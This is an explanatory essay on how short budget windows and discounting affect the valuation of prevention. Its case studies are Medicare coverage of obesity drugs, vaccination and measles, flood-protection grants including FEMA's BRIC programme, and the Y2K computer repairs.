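Since 2003 the law has barred Medicare from covering drugs for weight loss alone. In CBO's *How Would Authorizing Medicare to Cover Anti-Obesity Medications Affect the Federal Budget?* (2024), published that October, analysts estimated the effect of lifting the ban from January 2026, which left nine years of coverage inside the ten-year window. The drugs would cost $38 billion and better health would save $3 billion, for a net cost of $35 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates Medicare Coverage of Weight-Loss Drugs*, a summary by the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget. Fierce Healthcare's *CBO* covers the change from year to year:

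| | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on the drugs | $1.6 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Savings on other health care | under $50 million | about $1 billion |
| Federal cost per user | $5,600 | $4,300 |
| Savings per user | $50 | $650 |

Savings would grow from less than 3% of the drugs' cost to about 14%. This is the pattern one would expect from horizon bias.

CBO estimated low savings partly because it expected most patients to stop taking the drugs. Of 300,000 people starting in 2026, only 71,000 would still be taking them three years later, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *The CBO Report on Medicare and Anti-Obesity Medications*. The others would run up one to three years of costs and gain little. Someone who kept taking the drugs would save Medicare about $250 a year at first and $1,600 in the tenth year, still well below the price of the drugs. If the saving kept growing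 by the same amount each year and the price stayed at $4,300, the saving would equal the price after about 27 years, when a patient who started at 65 would be 92.

A longer window would not have reversed the result. CBO expected savings to grow in the second decade and drug prices to fall, but costs to still exceed savings, as CRFB reports. Federal spending would keep rising through 2044, according to The Hill's *Medicare coverage of weight loss drugs would cost $35B*.

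These forecasts could be wrong. In *The Federal Perspective on Coverage of Medications to Treat Obesity*, a presentation for CBO, Duchovny (2024) said the agency knew of no direct evidence that people who took the drugs later needed less of other kinds of health care, so its analysts had to rely on simulations and studies of weight-loss surgery. The USC Schaeffer Center objects that CBO ignored price competition between brands and took its drop-out rates from a period of drug shortages. It also projects that Medicare coverage of obesity treatments would bring Americans $4 trillion in benefits over three decades. That figure measures gains to patients, while CBO was counting federal money, so the two estimates don't conflict.

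In 2024 a House committee had already narrowed a coverage bill to reduce its estimated cost. The committee limited coverage to people who had taken the drugs under other insurance for at least a year before joining Medicare, which lowered the ten-year estimate to $1.7 billion.

In November 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would reinterpret the ban. *Medicare Coverage of Anti-Obesity Medications*, a page from ASPE, the health department's policy office, describes the proposal. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Authorizing Medicare and Medicaid to Cover Anti-Obesity Medication* (2024) estimates the ten-year cost to Medicare at $55.5 billion. The Trump administration declined to adopt the rule in April 2025. That November it announced agreements with the manufacturers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk under which Medicare would cover the drugs for some patients from mid-2026, at $245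 a month.

That comes to $2,940 a year, about half the cost per user that CBO had projected for 2026. It still exceeds the $1,600 that a persistent user would save Medicare in the tenth year, so coverage would probably remain a net cost. But the lower price narrowed the gap between cost and savings more than extending the estimate by another decade would have.

### Prevention that costs money over any period

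A preventive service is cost-saving if it lowers total spending, and cost-effective if it improves health enough to justify any added spending. Joshua Cohen, Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein reviewed hundreds of studies of prevention for a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which CBO summarised in its letter to Deal. Slightly under 20% of the services saved money. About 60% raised spending by an amount many experts consider reasonable for the health benefits. The rest were expensive relative to their benefits, and a few made people's health worse.

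Treatments for existing illness had much the same distribution. Few people expect heart surgery to pay for itself, so it is odd to reject a screening test for failing to do so.

Prevention often costs more than it saves because doctors can't tell in advance who will fall ill. Suppose a test costs $100, and one person in 1,000 would otherwise need $50,000 of treatment. Testing 1,000 people costs $100,000 and saves $50,000, even if the saving comes the next day. (Rose's prevention paradox also arises because many people must take part for one to benefit.) If doctors could identify people with three times the usual risk, the same 1,000 tests would save $150,000. And if the illness were fatal, testing everyone would prevent a death for a net $50,000, which almost any health service would consider good value.

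The most direct evidence against blaming the ten-year window comes from a study by researchers at the American Diabetes Association, the American Heart Association and the American Cancer Society. They projected that if many more people received recommended care to prevent heart disease, such as drugs to lower cholesterol, heart attacks and strokes would fall substantially over 30 years, but savings would offset only about 10% of the cost. A reviewer using a ten-year window would have been right to conclude that the care costs more than it saves.

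Many studies may also exaggerate the savings by comparing a service with doing nothing, when plenty of patients already receive it. If a new subsidy mostly pays for tests that people would have had anyway, it raises the government's costs and prevents few extra illnesses.

People change jobs and insurers, so the private insurer that pays for prevention may not be the one that saves on treatment years later. Insurers would have this reason not to pay even if they looked 30 years ahead.

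### A cigarette tax through 2085

Healthier people live longer, and the government pays for their pensions and medical care in the extra years. CBO examined these effects in a 2012 study of a 50-cent rise in the tax on a pack of cigarettes. Baumgardner, Bilheimer and colleagues (2013) summarised the study for the agency's blog in *CBO's Analysis of the Budgetary Impact of Policies*.

If the tax rose in 2013, almost 1.4 million more adults would be nonsmokers by 2021, and 10,000 people would be alive who would otherwise have died. Federal revenue would be $41 billion higher. Almost $38 billion of that would come from the tax itself and $3 billion mainly from healthier people working and earning more. Spending would fall by less than $1 billion.

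By 2085 there would be more than 3 million additional nonsmokers, including 200,000 people who would otherwise have died earlier, but federal spending would be higher than without the tax. The tax would lower Medicare spending in the first decade but start to raise it during the second, because more people would live long enough to need care. Social Security would pay more in pensions throughout, while Medicaid would continue to save money. A reviewer who looked only at federal spending would therefore favor the policy more over ten years than over seventy.

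When revenue is counted as well as spending, better health by itself would reduce deficits for about 50 years, because people who work longer pay more tax. After that, the added spending on people who live longer would exceed the extra revenue. With receipts from the policy's own tax included, the policy would reduce deficits throughout.

These health-related effects on the deficit were always smaller than 0.01% of national income, and even a modest value for the lives saved would outweigh them. Through 2021, better health improved the budget by less than $4 billion. Valuing the 10,000 additional people alive in 2021 at $1 million each, far below the values American regulators use, would add $10 billion. CBO did not make this calculation, because its job was to estimate the effect on the budget.

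### The Preventive Health Savings Act

The House passed the Preventive Health Savings Act 401-0 on 19 November 2026 and sent it to the Senate (Project Euthyna, *House votes 401-0 to let CBO count long-term savings*, 2026). The American Medical Association supports the bill and hopes that fuller estimates will encourage Congress to invest in measures that save lives and money (Lubell, *Extend the federal budget window to boost preventive health*, 2026).

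The Senate's version, U.S. Congress' *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025), would require CBO's director to determine, on request, whether a bill would reduce federal spending in years 11 to 30 through preventive care. The chair and senior minority member of a chamber's budget committee would have to make the request jointly with their counterparts on the committee responsible for the bill. If the director found a reduction, the director would have to describe and estimate it, and could publish a longer projection. Congress could not use the result to decide whether a bill complies with its budget rules.

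The change would therefore give members more information without making it easier to pay for prevention. The screening programme in the example above would still have an official score of −$1 billion, with a note on its later savings. CBO can already publish such notes, and its cigarette study covered a period much longer than 30 years.

The Senate text would also require CBO to report later savings but not later costs, so members might see long-run figures mainly for bills expected to save money later. Coverage of obesity drugs might get no long-run estimate, since CBO expected it to cost more than it saved through at least 2044. The text counts spending but not revenue, which would leave out most of the cigarette tax's effect on the budget.

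For some programmes, even 30 years is too short. The Society for Public Health Education (SOPHE, 2017) argued that very little of the federal savings from preventing childhood obesity may arrive in the first decade. A ten-year-old will normally wait 55 years to join Medicare, so a 30-year estimate would miss all of the Medicare savings.

Estimates over longer periods are also less reliable, and CBO has been wrong about savings even within ten years. In 2010 it projected that a new centre for testing ways to run Medicare and Medicaid would save money. It later estimated that the centre's work had increased federal spending between 2011 and 2020, according to CBO's *Health Care* page. That is a good reason to keep uncertain savings out of budget enforcement, but not to treat them as zero when deciding whether a programme is worthwhile.

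### Valuing childhood vaccination

Routine childhood vaccines are among the minority of preventive services that save money. *Health and Economic Benefits of Routine Childhood Immunizations*, a 2024 study by Zhou, Jatlaoui and colleagues from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimated the benefits for the 117 million American children born between 1994 and 2023. It compared the actual programme of nine vaccines with a scenario in which these children received none of the vaccines.

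In simplified form, the benefit for the children born in one year is

$$B = \sum_{d}\sum_{a}\frac{N_a\,(q_{d,a}-v_{d,a})\,k_d}{1.03^{\,a}}$$

Here *N* is the number of people alive at age *a*, *q* is the chance of catching disease *d* at that age without vaccination, *v* is the chance with vaccination, and *k* is the cost of a case. The discount rate is 3%. The researchers took *q* from disease rates before each vaccine existed and *v* mostly from recent surveillance. They followed each group of children for a full expected lifetime, so no budget window cut off the benefits.

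| Over the children's lifetimes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Illnesses averted | 508 million |
| Hospital stays averted | 32 million |
| Deaths averted | 1,129,000 |
| Net savings in medical and other direct costs | $540 billion |
| Net savings including lost work and earnings | $2.7 trillion |

The benefit-cost ratio, which divides discounted benefits by discounted costs, is 3.3 for direct costs alone and 10.9 with lost work and earnings included. The second is much higher partly because a child who survives may work for forty years. Those earnings start almost two decades after the vaccination, so a ten-year review would leave them out, though it would include many of the savings from preventing diseases of early childhood, such as measles.

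Diphtheria, a bacterial infection that can block the airway, accounts for 752,800 of the averted deaths, or about 25,000 for each year's births. That is two-thirds of the total, which would be 376,000 without it. Vaccination against diphtheria was already widespread by the 1940s, so the baseline dates from a time when homes were more crowded and hygiene was poorer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in these conditions may have reduced some diseases without vaccines, in which case their model would overstate the cases averted.

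This uncertainty matters less for the decision to vaccinate. If the broader benefits fell by two-thirds along with the deaths, they would still be worth $977 billion, more than three times the $268 billion cost. An earlier study found that vaccination saved money under worst-case assumptions about the baseline.

A budget committee usually decides how much to spend on vaccines, not whether to have them at all. The federal Vaccines for Children programme buys about half of the country's childhood vaccines and gives them to children whose families might not be able to afford them. If Congress cut its budget by a tenth, vaccination would not fall to zero, and some parents would pay for the vaccines themselves. The CDC researchers say it is hard to work out how much of the total benefit of vaccination comes from the programme. To value a cut, analysts would need to estimate how many children would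 miss their vaccines and how far disease would then spread.

### The measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. When 95% of people are immune, that number falls to 0.75 and an outbreak dies out, but at 90% it is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. A small decline in vaccination can therefore do no visible harm for years and then allow a large outbreak.

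Vaccination rates among American children starting school fell after 2020, but doctors reported only 49 measles cases in 2021, when the pandemic had reduced travel and contact. A yearly review would have shown no harm from the decline. In January 2025 an outbreak began in western Texas, centred on a county where only about 82% of children starting school were vaccinated against measles. By August, state officials had counted 762 cases, including 99 people admitted to hospital and two unvaccinated children who died. The country had more than 2,000 cases that year, the most in over three decades, and a larger outbreak in South Carolina continued into 2026.

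The outbreaks showed that measles is still dangerous. They also allow a rough check on part of the CDC model, in which 12.5% of measles cases lead to a hospital stay, compared with 13% in Texas. The model would predict 0.6 deaths among 762 cases. With that average, two or more deaths would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the Texas deaths don't contradict the model. The match on hospital stays could be partly luck, since officials probably missed many mild cases.

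The number of cases is much harder to check. In the CDC's counterfactual, about 3.5 million of the children born each year would catch measles, or nine in ten. The 2,000 cases in 2025 were less than a thousandth of that, because most people around each outbreak were immune and health workers were trying to stop it. Counting only those cases as the benefit of vaccination would underestimate it enormously. But the outbreaks can't confirm the 3.5 million figure, and they provide no evidence about diphtheria.

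They also don't show that a particular budget cut or official caused the harm. Vaccination rates in the worst-affected Texas county had been low for years, and many parents there had refused a free vaccine. To blame a policy, researchers would need to show that it lowered vaccination in the places where measles later spread.

Visible cases can still change what legislators are willing to fund. Congress set up the Vaccines for Children programme in response to the measles resurgence of 1989 to 1991.

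## Flood and storm protection in the United States

Public support for flood protection can rise after a disaster, but it may not last. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

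A levee may stand for fifty years, but American voters judge their president every four years. If they count only the results they have seen by election day, a president has little reason to build a levee.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined federal spending, disaster damage and votes in about 3,100 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, on things like flood control and emergency planning. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties, such as regular flooding or a consistent Republican vote, could not explain the result.

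Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When this spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's share of the vote there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in relief spending nationwide would cost about $122 million over four years and win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Over roughly the same years, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

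Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. In their data, a 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the 1% increase avoided about $49 million. It cost $6.7 million, so each dollar returned $7.37 in a single cycle. Assuming that the protection loses 6% of its effect each year and that money earns 4% interest, they estimated a total return over all later cycles of about $15 per dollar spent.

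That figure has a wide margin of error. Applying the same calculation to the usual 95% range for the 0.105% gives a range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average. If the government pays for the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will avoid less damage than the last one did. Officials also did not choose counties at random, so unmeasured differences between counties could account for part of the effect.

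A president who counted only benefits in the current term would miss the $7.37, because it arrives in a later one. But voters' short memories don't seem to explain the result. Relief had about the same effect on votes whether the researchers counted only the year before the election or all three years before. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than other projects. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to pay before a disaster happens, and holding elections less often would not change that.

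Voters may reward relief more than preparedness partly because relief puts money in people's hands. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared projects, so it is unclear from the data whether voters would reward it if it were paid directly to individuals.

### Distrust and poor information

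Voters might have a good reason not to reward politicians for spending on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters in the model are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they still re-elect incumbents at high rates and would punish one who spent more.

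A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an honest politician can be discouraged from building a needed levee. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and back an expensive flood project only when the town needs it, which is one term in ten. The other 20% want to please contractors and back one in half of their terms. When a politician proposes a levee, a voter who can't judge the engineering has reason to lower the estimated chance that the politician is honest from 80% to 44%. An honest politician who expects this reaction may leave the levee unbuilt, even if every voter cares about the next fifty years. A longer review period would help only if it let voters tell a useful levee from a wasteful one.

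Survey evidence suggests that people want at least some spending on prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does. People who had lived through a disaster gave no more than others. More patient people gave about two percentage points more, so impatience plays some part. Telling people how much damage preparedness could have prevented in Hurricane Katrina raised the share they gave to preparedness by about five points.

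Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

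People can support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 statewide referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums in general. Eleven votes are too few to show that preparedness is especially popular, but they suggest that voters will pay for it when asked directly.

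These findings are compatible with the election results, because survey respondents are told exactly what the governor spent, while real voters may never hear about a new culvert. Gilens and colleagues suggest that scarce publicity, and politicians' mistaken belief that the public prefers relief, may explain much of the underspending. Healy and Malhotra found a hint that publicity matters. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants for a well-publicised preparedness campaign called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways.

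### How engineers value a flood that does no damage

Voters rarely see an estimate of what a levee prevents, but engineers produce one routinely. They start with how often floods of each size occur, using river records and models of rainfall. For each size they estimate the damage with and without the levee, from the depth of the water and the value of the buildings it would reach. The expected yearly loss avoided is then

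$$A = \sum_k p_k\,\left(D_k^{\text{without}} - D_k^{\text{with}}\right)$$

where *p* is the yearly chance of a flood of size *k* and *D* is the damage it does.

Take an imaginary town that is considering a levee:

| Flood | Chance in a year | Damage without levee | Damage with levee | Expected yearly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | $4 million | $0 | $0.4 million |
| Major | 2% | $40 million | $0 | $0.8 million |
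| Severe | 0.8% | $100 million | $25 million | $0.6 million |
| Extreme | 0.2% | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |

The levee prevents an average of $1.8 million in flood damage a year. It prevents no damage from the extreme flood, which flows over the top. Suppose the levee costs $25 million to build and $0.2 million a year to maintain, and lasts 50 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth $46.3 million today and the costs $30.1 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5.

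Judged over ten years, the same levee looks like a mistake, with benefits of $15.4 million against costs of $26.7 million. It pays for itself only in its 22nd year. The town also has a 74% chance of having no major, severe or extreme flood in those first ten years, so residents could easily conclude that they had wasted their money.

The least certain number in such a calculation is usually the chance of a large flood. A river gauge with 60 years of records has a 55% chance of never having recorded a flood as large as the one expected once in a hundred years on average. Engineers therefore have to estimate the chance of such floods from records of smaller ones. Doubling the chance of the severe flood in the example would raise the yearly benefit by a third, to $2.4 million. People may also build more houses behind a new levee, which would increase the damage from an extreme flood.

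FEMA's mitigation grants pay for work that reduces future damage. According to GAO, applicants must generally compare the damage a project would avoid with its costs over the project's lifetime. This requirement addresses horizon bias in the choice between projects, but it doesn't determine how much money Congress or the president puts into the grants.

### Six dollars for one

The best-known estimate for the grants as a whole is that each dollar saves about $6. It comes from *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, for which the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit organisation that Congress established, studied 23 years of federal mitigation grants. The estimated saving per dollar was about $7 for river floods, $5 for wind, and $3 each for earthquakes and wildfires. Much of the flood money went to buying and demolishing houses that would otherwise have flooded again.

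Besides repairs, the institute counted deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, lost business and the cost of housing people elsewhere. It also used a low discount rate, about 2.2%, based on the government's cost of borrowing. If a project brings equal benefits every year for 75 years, raising the rate from 2.2% to 7% cuts their value by about 60%. A benefit-cost ratio of 6 would fall to about 2.3, still well above 1.

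The high average is also partly a result of screening, because FEMA normally required applicants to show that their projects would be cost-effective before funding them. The average doesn't mean that a town could pick any flood project and expect to save six times its cost.

The margin of error around Healy and Malhotra's $15 easily includes the institute's $6. The institute's researchers modelled what future disasters would do to particular kinds of building, while Healy and Malhotra used recorded damage to property and crops and left out deaths and injuries. Both estimates put benefits well above costs, and because the methods are so different, this agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

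After Hurricane Andrew exposed poor construction in 1992, Florida adopted a stricter statewide building code. In a 2018 study of insurance losses, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done estimated that the code cut wind damage by as much as 72% and saved about $6 for each dollar it added to building costs. The study examined a building code rather than a grant, but it compared houses that went through actual windstorms.

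FEMA also carries out loss-avoidance studies after floods. Engineers use the depth the water reached to calculate the damage it would have done to houses the agency had already raised or removed. They don't have to estimate how often such a flood comes, but they still have to model the damage that didn't happen. The drawback is that they study places that flooded. If a major flood struck the imaginary town in the levee's third year, such a study would put the levee's benefit at $40 million, more than it cost to build. After ten dry years, it would put the benefit at zero. Both figures would be misleading, and the only way to correct them is to average over many towns, including those that stayed dry.

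### The discount rate

A dollar of damage avoided in 50 years is worth 23 cents today at a discount rate of 3%, and 3 cents at 7%. For the levee, the choice of rate settles the matter:

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 50 years | Levee's benefits | Levee's costs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37 cents | $56.6 million | $31.3 million | 1.8 |
| 3% | 23 cents | $46.3 million | $30.1 million | 1.5 |
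| 7% | 3 cents | $24.8 million | $27.8 million | 0.9 |

At a 7% discount rate, the levee would not pay for itself even if it lasted forever. An official who rejects it at that rate may therefore have considered its benefits over a very long period.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates for most federal agencies. From 2003, OMB's Circular A-4, which covers regulations, required agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a single rate of 2%, falling slowly for effects many decades away. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version, so agencies analysing regulations in 2026 must again use 3% and 7%.

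That order dealt only with regulations. Grants and other spending programmes come under another circular, A-94, which set a discount rate of 7% in 1992. OMB lowered it to 3.1% in 2023 and can change it separately, so grant applicants have to check which rate applies to their round. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's large levees, follows neither circular for these projects. A 1974 law ties its rate to the government's borrowing costs, and the rate was 3.25% for fiscal year 2026.

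The financial argument for a high discount rate is that the money could be invested elsewhere. A dollar invested at 7% grows to about $29 in 50 years. If a dollar spent on the levee would save less than that, the town's grandchildren would be better off with the investment. OMB's 7% was an estimate of what private capital earns before tax. It makes sense if the taxes for the levee would otherwise have gone into private investment, but less sense if people would have spent most of the money or if nobody would set the returns aside for flood victims. The 3% rate was based on what savers earn on government bonds, and the 2% rate updated it after interest rates fell.

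The ethical argument is about how to treat people who live later. Economists often write the rate as

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

where *δ* is the discount for time alone, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 50 years will be 2.7 times as rich, and a dollar's loss will hurt them less. That justifies some discounting. Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher and mathematician who laid the groundwork for this formula in 1928, thought that *δ* should be zero, because a person's suffering matters as much whenever it happens. With *δ* at zero, *η* at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 2%. Someone who sets *δ* at 1% and *η* at 2 gets 5% from the same growth.

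Growth also increases the damage a flood can do. If the value of the town's buildings grows by 2% a year, so does the damage the levee prevents, and the levee then passes even at a 7% discount rate, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2. An analyst who discounts future benefits because the town will be richer, but values its houses at today's prices, leaves out this increase in the levee's benefits.

When the right discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate falls over longer periods. If 3% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of a dollar received in 50 years is 13 cents, the same as at a constant rate of 4.1%. Over 200 years the equivalent constant rate falls to 3.4%, because almost all of the remaining value comes from the 3% case. This reasoning was behind the declining rates in the 2023 circular.

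### The cancelled BRIC grants

Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) was FEMA's largest competitive grant programme for reducing damage before a disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress pays for it partly by allowing the president to set aside an extra 6% of certain disaster aid. Relief spending therefore generates money for prevention, regardless of what voters think about levees that year. Huge aid payments during the COVID-19 pandemic made the fund unusually large.

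On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "focused on 'climate change' initiatives and riddled with inefficiencies", according to Granted AI's *$11 Billion in FEMA Disaster Reimbursements Are Stuck in Limbo*. About $882 million would return to the Treasury or go to Congress to reassign, and FEMA would cancel projects from earlier years if it had not yet paid out their money. At the institute's average of $6 for each dollar, $882 million of grants would have avoided about $5.3 billion of losses, mostly long after the budget year in which the money was saved.

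The complaint about inefficiency had some basis. By March 2025, FEMA had awarded $2.5 billion of the $4.8 billion available but had reimbursed only $62 million and closed out just 37 projects, according to a GAO audit described in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). A five-year delay lowers the value of a project's benefits by 14% at a 3% discount rate and by 29% at 7%. At either rate, a good project that starts five years late still keeps most of the value that would be lost by cancelling it.

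FEMA's stated objections were to the programme's purpose and management, and the administration also wanted states to take more responsibility for disasters. FEMA did not argue that the projects' benefits would come too late. Cancellation was easier because the money came back at once and any flood damage would come later, but this does not show that horizon bias caused the decision.

Twenty states sued in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), FEMA and the Justice Department then told the court that they had not ended BRIC after all. In August, Judge Richard Stearns barred the government from spending the money on anything else while the case continued. On 11 December he ruled that the government had ended the programme unlawfully and permanently forbade the termination. The decision rested largely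 on Congress's control over federal spending. It did not require FEMA to fund any particular project and left the agency free to replace BRIC with a different mitigation programme later.

FEMA set no date for restarting, so the states went back to court in February 2026. On 6 March, Stearns gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. It did so on 25 March, offering a combined $1 billion for two years of grants, with applications due by 23 July (FEMA, 2026). FEMA had awarded no BRIC grants to local projects from April 2025 to March 2026. In June, *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reported that some communities had already scaled back their plans.

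In late 2026 BRIC was therefore still legally in force and had taken applications for a new round, but was still recovering from the lost year. GAO's audit, published in October, found that FEMA had typically needed seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. At that pace, towns that applied in July 2026 would get a decision between February and April 2027, before most of them had begun to build.

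## The Year 2000 computer repairs

Everyone knew the date of the Year 2000 fault, or Y2K, years ahead, whereas a town can't know in which year its next large flood will come. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never great. This case differs from most of the earlier ones because people may have spent too much on safety rather than too little.

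### Two-digit years

*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, traces the fault to the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive. Programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000, but many stayed in use. A computer that reads "00" as 1900 can go wrong when it sorts records by date, checks an expiry date or works out an age. It would make someone born in 1965 −65 years old in 2000. Two-digit years had already caused an error in 1992, when 104-year-old Mary Bandar was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer read her birth year, "88", as 1988. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, recounts her case and calls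 two-digit years a sensible choice for the 1960s.

Computer specialists were discussing the Year 2000 fault by the 1980s, but a 1995 survey found that only 8% of British organisations had checked all their systems for it. Horizon bias may help explain the delay, since a manager who paid for repairs in 1988 would have left the benefit to a successor. By 1998 the deadline was less than two years away, within even a short review period, so horizon bias can't explain the heavy spending that followed.

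Nobody knows exactly how much the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, uses a figure of $100 billion for the United States, including $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. Other US estimates went up to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200 billion for private organisations alone to $500 billion, a figure from a Newsweek journalist.

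The failures were few and mostly brief. An American intelligence satellite's ground station could not process data properly until 3 January. Wind-shear warning systems stopped at eight sites for up to two hours and 12 minutes, which could have mattered in bad weather. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Willemssen, 2000), reported no Y2K errors that interrupted power, telephone or water services in the United States.

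### Faults that engineers found

The repairers had good evidence that the fault was real. At Britain's Ministry of Defence, 35% of systems needed fixing and 18% needed major work, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), though it is unclear whether these percentages refer to all 30,000 vulnerable systems or only the 1,700 critical ones. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system then refused to let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for paying staff stopped working.

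Some people never made the repairs. More than 7,000 American merchants had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software, although the supplier said it had told users about it in February 1999. In the first days of January 2000, the old version charged customers twice in more than 470,000 transactions, or about 67 per merchant. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a later report with the same title as the testimony, counted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from health-care providers that had not upgraded.

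Unrepaired software did fail, but these failures were easy to fix. By 19 January more than 5,800 of the merchants had fixed their systems, and a week later the card companies had reversed the vast majority of the duplicate charges. The charges were a nuisance for shoppers, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened if a large bank had left its central accounts unrepaired.

Engineers most overestimated the danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and factory controllers. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. If the world had 7 billion such devices, a figure Thomas takes from a British government report, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to 70,000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United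 Nations, observed that a "failure" often meant only that a machine recorded the wrong date but kept working.

### Places that prepared little

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger in print before 1 January 2000. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He says that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure". His main evidence is that countries and small firms that did little also suffered little. Italy, for example, repaired only critical systems, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999.

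This is stronger evidence than the lack of trouble in the United States, because many experts had expected problems in such places. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. When the Cooperation Center forecast only limited disruption, an analyst quoted by Computerworld said it was "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready. An official at Morgan Stanley admitted afterwards that her group had expected "some significant blowouts", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

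In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a system in Bari erased its 1999 data. Other failures probably went unreported, since companies and governments had little reason to publicise their mistakes. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported some in many of them. Under-reporting can hide the costs of many small failures, but not a disaster such as a national blackout.

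Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that prepared little had less to repair. Some certainly used fewer computers, but this is only part of the answer. The Cooperation Center adjusted spending in 50 countries for the number of automated systems in each, and its index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The adjustment may miss differences in the age and complexity of those systems. Quiggin adds that Italy had many computers, and that a less advanced country should have had more old software. Neither side had a count of old systems to settle the point. The Senate committee conceded that people knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were.

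A better explanation is that latecomers used other people's work. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1–2 per line of code, but better tools later cut this to a few cents. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost at least $500,000 in 1996, but might have cost $15,000 in 1999, at three cents a line. Latecomers could also skip equipment that others had already tested and found safe, and multinational companies repaired their own plants wherever they were. A country could therefore spend little and still end up with mostly repaired systems.

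Quiggin answers that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. This is a good argument against Australia's early spending, but it doesn't show that the whole world could have waited, because somebody had to write the repair tools and test the equipment first.

Waiting to repair systems until they failed, known as "fix on failure", clearly worked for many small firms, and even some larger operators managed without repairs for a while. Staff at a power station in Kazakhstan controlled 250 devices per generating unit by hand because there was no money to replace the old system. A firm whose accounts fail when most other systems are working can hire a programmer, but if every bank, shop and tax office had waited, they would all have needed the same programmers in January 2000.

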